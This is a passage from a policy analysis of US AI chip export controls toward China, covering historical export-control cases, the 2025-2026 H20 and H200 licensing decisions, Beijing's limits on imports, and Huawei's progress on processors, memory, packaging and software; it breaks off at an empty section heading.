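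The American share would probably have fallen anyway. It was unusually high in the late 1990s because American companies were building dozens of satellites for two new telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, both of which went bankrupt. The telecoms crash then cut orders for everyone. European manufacturers were already competitive and had government support, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper in the first years of the new rules. With perhaps 20 large commercial orders in a typical year, a few contracts could also shift market shares a lot. American companies seem to have lost some sales because of the law, but it can't explain the whole fall.

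The law did keep most Western satellites off Chinese rockets, because very few manufacturers could do without American parts. Even the French alternative turned out to depend on them. In 2013 the State Department penalised Aeroflex, an American electronics company, for unlicensed exports of space components, some of which had gone into the supposedly unrestricted satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product. A law of January 2013 had let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, and in 2014 the administration moved most communications satellites and their parts. Washington kept the ban on exports to China, having decided that it could do so without imposing the same rules on everyone else.

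### Jet engines

The American and European governments stopped selling arms to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but Russia sold it fighters and engines. China therefore had modern military aircraft long before it could make good engines for them. National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal*, published in 2011, judged two Chinese-built fighters, the J-10 and J-11B, roughly equal to those in advanced air forces. Both still relied on imported Russian turbofans, the type of jet engine modern fighters use.

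*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. It compares China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, with Germany's attempt to match *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany caught up within three to five years, and by the Battle of Jutland in 1916 its gunners were about as accurate as the British. China's stealth fighter was still inferior twenty years after the programme began, even though China seemed to have the easier task. Its economy grew by 3,092 per cent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 per cent for Germany from 1890 to 1916, and its military spending rose by 920 per cent, while Germany's only doubled. China also had foreign investment, joint ventures and cyber espionage to help it.

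Complexity is part of the explanation. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each extra component can interfere with many others. In a turbofan, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Gilli and Gilli also stress tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing the work and never fully write down. Even its original owner can lose it. When the United States set out to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it could no longer make Fogbank, the code name for a warhead material it had produced in the 1980s, because few records survived and most of the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Thousands of people each hold a small part of the knowledge needed to build a modern fighter, so hiring or kidnapping a few of them would not help a rival much.

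This is why espionage helped China less than many people expected. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), the same two scholars cite reports that China stole more than 50 terabytes of data on American fighters, radars, missiles and engines over 15 years. They found that stolen data is most useful to a country with only one or two problems left to solve. China had many problems with engines, including materials and precision machining, and an engine for its most advanced fighter exploded during ground tests.

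Two cases are too few to establish a general law, and outsiders have to judge secret aircraft from limited evidence. The article also stops in 2018, and China kept developing its engines after that. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (ISIC Japan, 2021) reports that by 2021 some newer J-20 stealth fighters appeared to carry a Chinese engine comparable to the Russian one. Both engines were probably too weak for an aircraft of that weight, and analysts expected a stronger Chinese engine, the WS-15, around 2025. Chinese engines have since replaced Russian ones in most new Chinese fighters. Work on the first of them began in the 1980s, so it took roughly three decades to get a dependable engine into wide use.

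It is hard to say how much of that delay came from Western refusals. Western governments would have been very unlikely to teach China to make their best engines, even if they had sold it aircraft. Russian sales may also have slowed the domestic effort by giving the air force something better to fly. Supporters of chip sales hope American chips would slow domestic chip development in the same way.

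### Whether selling brings influence

Governments have long sold weapons in the hope of gaining influence over the buyer. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 cases from 1950 to 1992 in which the United States used arms transfers to try to change a recipient's behaviour. He classed each as a success or a failure and tested 16 factors that might explain the outcome. The Cato Institute's *Risky Business* reports that he counted 80 successes, or 42 per cent. The institute, which wants far fewer arms sales, objects that in 30 of these Washington was simply buying something, such as access to a military base or to raw materials. Excluding those 30 cases, it puts the success rate at 31 per cent.

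That figure may be too low. It equals 50 successes out of 161 attempts, which excludes successful purchases but still counts any failed attempts to make one. Excluding purchases may also be wrong, since most people would call it a concession if a Gulf government agreed to pay for American data centres in return for chips. The higher figure has problems too, because Sislin looked only at immediate results, and a recipient that gives way can go back on it later.

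His findings on when attempts succeed are more useful than his overall success rate. The United States succeeded more often when it offered rewards, when it wanted a change in foreign policy, when it dealt with civilian governments and when it supplied more of the recipient's arms. It also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when it was more powerful. The finding about supply fits the bargaining model, in which a buyer with few alternatives has to concede more. But all these attempts were aimed at countries Washington was willing to arm, so they are a much better guide to the Gulf than to China.

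In *Arms for influence?*, Spindel (2023) argues that arms buyers often influence sellers. Her evidence comes from American archives on two Cold War allies. In the 1970s Washington wanted better relations with China and would have liked to stop arming Taiwan. Taiwanese leaders kept reminding American officials of their loyalty and warning that other allies were watching. They got permission to build F-5E fighters in Taiwan, and American arms sales to the island rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, the year after Washington broke off formal relations. Pakistan made similar appeals and also threatened to move closer to China, but its dealings with China made its claims of loyalty hard to believe, and it won little. Spindel chose these cases to show how such influence works, so they do not show how common it is. They do suggest that a buyer can lose goodwill by threatening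 to switch suppliers.

More recent cases are also mixed. Hartung's *The Impact of U.S. Arms Sales on National and Global Security* (2022) notes that Saudi Arabia cut oil production that year, annoying many in Washington, although the United States supplied 70 per cent of its weapons. Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defences over American objections and lost its place in the F-35 programme. But the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) reports that Turkey then held back from activating the S-400s, for fear of further sanctions and of losing other Western aircraft. This concession was real but narrow, and Turkey went on defying Washington in Syria and elsewhere.

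A supplier may also have influence it does not try to use. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) finds that military aid tends to influence partners most when it comes with conditions, but that American officials often prefer persuasion because partners can credibly threaten to turn to other powers. The Stimson Center thinks the officials worry too much about this. If arms sales have given the United States unreliable influence, it is odd to assume that a rival would gain much more by taking its place. The same doubt applies to the fear that buying Chinese chips would bring a Gulf state under Beijing's influence.

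A seller of AI chips has less to withhold after delivery than a seller of fighter jets, which need spare parts and maintenance for decades. But a new generation of chips comes out every year or two, so a buyer who wants to keep up has to buy again far more often than an air force does.

### What decides whether a substitute appears

The easiest way to replace a refused product is to buy one that a rival already makes. The Gulf monarchies could do this for drones, and satellite operators could buy from European manufacturers. China has no such foreign alternative for AI chips, because the companies that could supply it with the best processors are American or depend on American technology. A Gulf state could in principle buy AI chips from Huawei.

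A buyer may be slow to switch even when a rival supplier exists, because it has usually built a good deal around the product it already owns. The Stimson Center points out that Turkey, the largest foreign operator of the American F-16, would have to rebuild its maintenance and logistics to change aircraft. Pakistan has bought more than 40 per cent of its arms from China since the 1960s, yet it still made small concessions to keep its F-16s flying. A developer that changes chips has to adapt its software, but that should take much less time than retraining an air force, and a country that is only starting to build data centres has little to convert.

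A buyer with no other supplier has to make the technology itself, and complexity then matters most. Making an advanced AI chip takes more than a thousand steps, some on lithography machines that the United States and its allies refuse to sell to China. Chips resemble jet engines in this respect, but they tolerate faults much better. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. A chip consists largely of identical blocks, and its maker can switch off the bad ones. Nvidia sells the main version of the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks enabled. Unlike an air force with weak engines, an AI developer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes extra electricity and networking.

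Tacit knowledge slows the copying of chips much as it slowed the copying of engines. A factory gets from a few working chips per wafer to many by finding and fixing thousands of small faults, and much of what its engineers learn never appears in a blueprint. But they learn it by making chips, so a country that is refused them can fund its own practice if it has a large home market. Turkey did something like this after the American arms embargo of 1975 to 1978. According to the Stimson Center, the shortage spurred investment in domestic arms production, and over the following decades the share of equipment that Turkey bought abroad fell from 70 to 30 per cent. China has a much larger market than Turkey, so it has more room to learn this way.

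AI chips differ from drones most in scale. The UAE could build a useful drone force with a few dozen aircraft, which a Chinese factory could supply without leaving China's air force short. A large AI cluster needs hundreds of thousands of processors, and a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Until Chinese factories make more good AI chips than Chinese companies want, a Gulf government that Washington turns down will struggle to buy a Chinese substitute, as the UAE did with the Wing Loong drone.

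## American AI chips licensed for China, 2022 to 2026

China has no other foreign supplier of advanced AI chips, so it should be a good test of whether American sales create dependence. Washington spent three years tightening the limits on those sales and then relaxed them in December 2025. Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the newly permitted chips, but their own government kept most of them out.

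### From the A800 to the H200

The October 2022 controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both, so the company sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but nearly the same processing power. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) notes that the same update targeted shipments through third countries.

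Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but reads from memory faster. It is therefore poorly suited to training models but well suited to running them, because a chip has to read a model's weights repeatedly to generate an answer. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, above all in memory.

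The committee was protesting against the Trump administration's reversal on the H20. In April 2025 the administration had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped the trade. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it, so American permission was no longer enough to make a sale. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

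In December 2025, some weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump offered China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power. Nellis, reporting for Reuters, called the decision a marked break with the practice of Trump's first administration and of Biden's. Nvidia had also asked to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, but Trump never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

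### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Its rule covers chips that score below 21,000 for total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H200 scores about 16,000 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000. The rule also limits memory bandwidth, which excludes chips that are within the score limit but read memory very fast.

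Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes that it will refuse a license to ship the same chip to China from a third country. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the chips have to travel to the United States before they can go to China. There, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the deal tests a sample from each batch. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared, but it can't show how the buyer will use them.

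The detour also lets Washington collect money. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and taxing the chips as imports avoids that ban. The revenue gives the government a small financial reason to keep the trade going, which makes a threat to end it slightly less believable.

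The volume cap for each product is half of its American shipments since its launch in the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this would permit roughly 787,500 H200s and 29,600 of AMD's comparable MI325X. Allowing for errors in the sales data, it put the combined ceiling at no more than about a million chips. The ceiling will hardly rise, because American customers now prefer newer chips.

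Buyers also have to screen their customers and block unauthorised remote access. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users based in, or owned by parties in, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The list gives American officials some view of who will use the chips, but the buyer does the screening.

Chinese companies cannot buy chips under the rule for their data centres abroad. In The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that a large Chinese technology company could not, for example, buy H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. He presented this as protecting American cloud companies from Chinese competition. The restriction meets McGuire's objection that chips sold to China could end up in Chinese data centres around the world, though until November 2026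 a Chinese company could still rent American chips in Malaysia from somebody else.

### What Washington approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made public the licence records from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies applied to send China 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications. In a single application, Nvidia asked to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies. BIS approved a total of 150,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

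Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the ratio of about one in four as a sign that the process was working. He also called H200 sales to China a rounding error, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the approved total falls within the Institute for Progress's estimated range for the volume cap. BIS may therefore have approved about as many chips as its own rule allowed, and the low ratio would then mainly reflect how many chips the companies requested. The quantity is also large for China, even if it is tiny for Nvidia. The institute estimated that a million of these chips would have given Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026.

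The committee drew attention to four buyers: Tencent, Alibaba (75,000 chips), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with China's military. Together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, who had opposed the sales from the start, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

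The dates weaken his point somewhat. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon added the other three only in June 2026, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). So when BIS approved the chips, the share for listed companies was 17 per cent. Being on the list also does not in itself bar a company from buying American chips. Still, BIS knew what the Pentagon thought of Tencent and approved more chips for it than for any of the other three.

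The records are more damaging on customer checks, where they show that exporters cannot be relied on to judge their own customers. That is a serious weakness in a rule that asks them to certify so much. The committee found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Several of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms whose offices The New York Times later found empty. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called both of them fake companies. He did not say that BIS had approved sales to them, and the bureau says that several agencies take part in its decisions.

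### Whether chips for China displace American orders

The rule protects both American orders and the factory capacity needed to fill them. The Institute for Progress says Nvidia's ability to meet this condition depends on whether it sells from stock or makes new chips.

Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Sales of the Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200, had fallen from 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 as customers moved to Blackwell. The institute found only weak evidence that selling this stock to China would deprive Americans of anything. It did allow that some American customers might have wanted the chips at the $27,000 reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, since American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000.

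New production is another matter. The H200 and its successors all need advanced silicon wafers, a packaging process that TSMC dominates, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. All three were scarce in 2026, and some customers offered double the normal price to secure supply. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and a B200 uses eight of the same kind. So the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for:

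100,000 × 6/8 = 75,000 B200s

A B200 has about 2.27 times the processing power of an H200, and 0.75 × 2.27 is about 1.7. So for every unit of computing power that China gained from a newly made H200, B200 customers would have to wait for about 1.7 units.

The institute describes these figures as maximums because they assume that suppliers cannot make more memory. They also assume that the displaced chips would all have gone to Americans. Most probably would have, since the institute estimates that about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence for the argument than these figures are. The company made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, then stopped in March while it waited for Beijing to permit imports. It reportedly used the freed capacity for its next generation of chips, Rubin, which American customers wanted.

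Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. That is plausible for the chips already in its warehouses, which could have filled most of the approved orders. It is less plausible for new chips, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the company would be unable to meet demand for Blackwell and Rubin. Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported on the day the rule took effect that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, expected the memory shortage to limit the number of licences.

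The earlier formula for the effect of a sale includes only compute in China. An estimate of the effect on America's lead should also subtract whatever American developers lose when a sale uses up parts they needed.

### What Nvidia shipped and what arrived

An American licence does not mean that a company has shipped the chips or that China has let them in. As of 11 May, BIS records listed the chips as "approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that shipments had begun but had been very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

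Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to Financial Express, this figure covers every licensed Hopper product, and Nvidia has not said how much of it came from the H200. If all of it did, at $27,000 a chip, Nvidia sold about 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of the number approved. Those chips would equal roughly a third of what China could make in a year, by the Institute for Progress's measure. They would noticeably help a few Chinese developers but do little to close the gap with the United States.

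Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $27,000 each those chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted them as sold yet, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the H200s shipped for China have not reached the mainland, and any of those made in 2026 used up scarce memory and are now sitting unused.

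On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The day before, BIS had issued a rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies abroad. Huang, who had resigned on 12 November, returned as chief executive on 23 November. His return raised hopes that Nvidia would take a softer line on the new rule, but CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report, found little sign that it would.

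Nvidia can afford to stop, since the $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter and its total revenue had doubled in a year. In the bargaining model, it is a seller with plenty of other customers waiting, so a threat to cut China off would be believable, at least from the company. But a halt without a stated reason or demand does not test whether such a threat would win concessions. The threat could win them only if Chinese companies depended on the chips, and Beijing had made sure that they received few.

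### Why Beijing kept out chips its companies wanted

Chinese companies wanted the H200 enough to order two million of them, and CNA reports that China's leading AI developers still rely heavily on Nvidia to build their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training, which need the most compute. Beijing has not fully explained why it overrode these companies, so outsiders have to infer its motives from its actions.

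Beijing may have blocked the orders because it was confident in Chinese chips. White House officials seem to have thought this confidence was justified, since they defended the H200 decision partly by citing the strength of Huawei's systems. If Chinese chips were already good substitutes, the claim that sales keep China dependent would fail. But then Chinese companies would not have ordered two million H200s, and the government would not have needed to stop them. Beijing could be betting on what Huawei will make in a few years while knowing that its developers are worse off today without the H200s.

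Fear of dependence better explains Beijing's limits on imports. Beijing seems to be admitting only what its own industry cannot yet supply, some 10,000 chips each for several leading companies, with hundreds of thousands held at the border. Financial Express likewise attributes the limits to Beijing's effort to move its companies to domestic processors. China also had good reason to doubt the supply. Within a year, Washington had stopped sales of the H20, resumed them, taken a share of the revenue and then offered a different chip under new conditions. A Chinese company that had planned its next model around the H200 would have been in trouble when Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

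On this reading, supporters of sales are right that American chips create dependence, which Beijing is trying to prevent. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". But Washington cannot keep Chinese customers if Beijing will not let them buy. Sales can still create some dependence among the few developers allowed American chips, which are the ones that matter most at the frontier.

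Beijing might also have been bargaining. McGuire thought so when China turned down the H20, and the offer of the better H200 a few months later seems to support him. But China then held back most of the H200s too. It could have been holding out for Blackwell or for fewer conditions, since a Chinese official might dislike chips that pass through an American laboratory and require a list of their users to be given to the American government. As of November 2026, China had obtained neither Blackwell nor fewer conditions. If it was bargaining, its refusals are weak evidence of whether it could manage without American chips, and Washington probably had more leverage than they suggested.

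The three motives can coexist, and different parts of the Chinese government may hold different ones. Fear of dependence fits the evidence best, because it explains both the large orders and the small quotas. If Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong as soon as Huawei runs short, it is rationing imports to protect an industry. If it releases them only after Washington makes a concession, McGuire's reading will look more plausible. Either way, American permission has given Beijing an option it did not have in 2024, since it may be able to draw on a large stock of good chips when it needs them without having built its industry around them.

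### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

China's clearest leverage over American chip policy comes from its sales of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and other products. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of the metals, and in October it widened the controls.

Washington had meanwhile widened its own export controls. The Entity List names foreign companies that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence, and listed companies had found they could buy those goods through unlisted subsidiaries. To stop this, BIS published the affiliates rule in the Federal Register on 30 September 2025. The rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies.

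The affiliates rule was in force for only six weeks. When Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* recounts. Washington suspended a security measure it had only just introduced because American manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths. In Hirschman's terms, China used the influence effect of its own exports. But the rule was also useful to Washington as something to trade.

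The concession was limited because exporters need a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any company in China, listed or not, so the suspension did not clear H200s for export. It mattered more for the parts, tools and less advanced chips that an unlisted subsidiary can buy freely. BIS expected the suspension to spare exporters only 245 licence applications over the year, but this figure leaves out deals that companies would have dropped rather than apply for a licence.

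The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. In September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, announced that the two governments had extended their truce by two months. BIS then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China extended several of its own suspensions by two months, and on 24 November it agreed to keep its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that China has kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales to American military users. Each government can therefore restore its restrictions within weeks. The day after China's announcement, Washington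 said it planned a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing reserved the right to respond.

China has this leverage because of its rare earths, whether or not the United States sells it chips, and only new sources outside China would reduce it much. The leverage has also had limits. During the truce, Washington refused to sell Blackwell chips and, just as Trump was about to meet Xi again in Shenzhen, issued the November rule against renting compute to Chinese companies. Some accounts treat the H200 licences as part of the bargain too. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), for example, calls them an arrangement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. If so, China mostly declined to import the chips it had bargained for.

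## Huawei's AI chips and whether China can supply itself

Beijing can keep out American chips only if its developers have another source of computing power, and the largest domestic source is Huawei. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes most of their processors. In 2026 Huawei leads the Chinese market, but the total computing power of the chips it produces is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. SMIC could make many more processors than Huawei uses, but for now memory is in short supply. As that shortage eases, the weakness of the processors will matter more.

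Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists three physical inputs for an AI chip: the processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins them. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and of the leading type of packaging. Developers also need software to use the finished chips.

### Processors without the best lithography machines

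Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older deep-ultraviolet machines use 193. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, which cost more than $100 million each. China was due to receive its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

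SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes with older machines, and each pass takes time and adds another chance of misalignment. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two to one until 2030. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's reported yield, the share of chips that work, below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

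Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, the single piece of silicon that holds the processor. If faults fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of faults per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of a factory's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of its 800-square-millimetre AI dies would.

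Low yields on large dies probably explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses smaller dies than its predecessor. The Ascend 910C of 2025 combined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC, while the 950 combines two of about 400. At the fault rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent. With its smaller dies, the 950 does less arithmetic per second than the 910C and about half as much as Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

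China is trying to build its own EUV machine. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that former ASML engineers at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have assembled a prototype with parts from older ASML machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips. Chinese engineers already know that the method works and can study ASML's parts, but a chip industry needs dozens of reliable machines. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030.

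Older machines can still produce a lot of chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, and a few per cent of the capacity would be enough for more than a million. Huawei is also building its own factories. In 2024 and 2025, it relied on more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of export controls.

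### Memory

The United States announced its ban on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, by Patel and colleagues' count. China built up 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that the memory shortage would sharply cut Huawei's output. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if memory were not a limit.

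Huawei seems to have done better than expected by redesigning its chip. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and that half of them, a version called the 950PR, will use plainer memory similar to that in phones and laptops. Huawei markets this memory as its own form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI infers that it is the plainer kind from a purported photograph and from the chip's memory bandwidth, which is half that of the 910C. The 950PR is suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic, but less suited to writing the answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, the version that writes the answer.

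No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT has sent samples of its most advanced type, HBM3E, to several chip designers, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean manufacturer SK hynix. In tests, the samples performed more like the previous generation. These problems cast some doubt on Epoch AI's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But CXMT can afford to keep trying, because it made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost all of it from ordinary memory.

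Huawei will present its own design for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data connections, twice the number in the current HBM4 standard. unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) notes that Huawei has not published a yield, a production date or the speed of each connection, which is needed to calculate the total bandwidth. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian report, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B300. Huawei's earlier roadmap had put the 960 in the last quarter of that year. An early launch would be an achievement, but Huawei could still lack the memory to make many of the chips.

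### Packaging and linking chips together

China is better placed in packaging, because foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms for decades. Huawei is relying on this experience. It plans to double performance with each generation from the Ascend 950 to the 970 in 2028, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. According to Epoch AI, most of the improvement will therefore have to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. One bad component can ruin a whole package, and the more good silicon the package contains, the more is lost. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* still lists advanced packaging among the technologies to which China has severely limited access.

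In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. American export controls don't cover many of the machines used for this, which may be why Huawei chose it. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with only one or two in a hundred stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans no stacked Ascend before 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips built on a much finer process.

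Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, and any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's newest system connects 8,192, but Epoch AI explains that distant chips have to share slower links, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works in practice. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Huawei could build only about 600 of these systems by the end of 2027, even with very high chip production.

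### Software and the models that use Huawei's chips

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. These problems reduce the performance they get from Huawei's chips. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which Huawei's 910C reached about 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, compared with the 76 per cent expected from its published figures. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

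Training on Chinese chips is possible, however. In January 2024 iFlytek released what was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on them. In 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing developer, said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, on Huawei hardware from start to finish. These are the developers' own accounts, and none of the three models led the field. China's leading companies have mostly kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run finished models.

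Chinese chips have improved most at running models. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites Morgan Stanley data from May 2026 that put the Ascend 950 and a rival chip from the Chinese designer Cambricon at 50 to 150 per cent faster than Nvidia's H20 at producing text. Less than a year earlier, a congressional committee had written that the H20 was well ahead of anything Huawei could make. If Morgan Stanley is right, Beijing gave up little when it turned away the H20. China gives up much more by turning away the far more powerful H200.

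DeepSeek has spent months rewriting its core code for CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. Epoch AI thinks this kind of work could start a cycle in which demanding customers expose faults, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more customers. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

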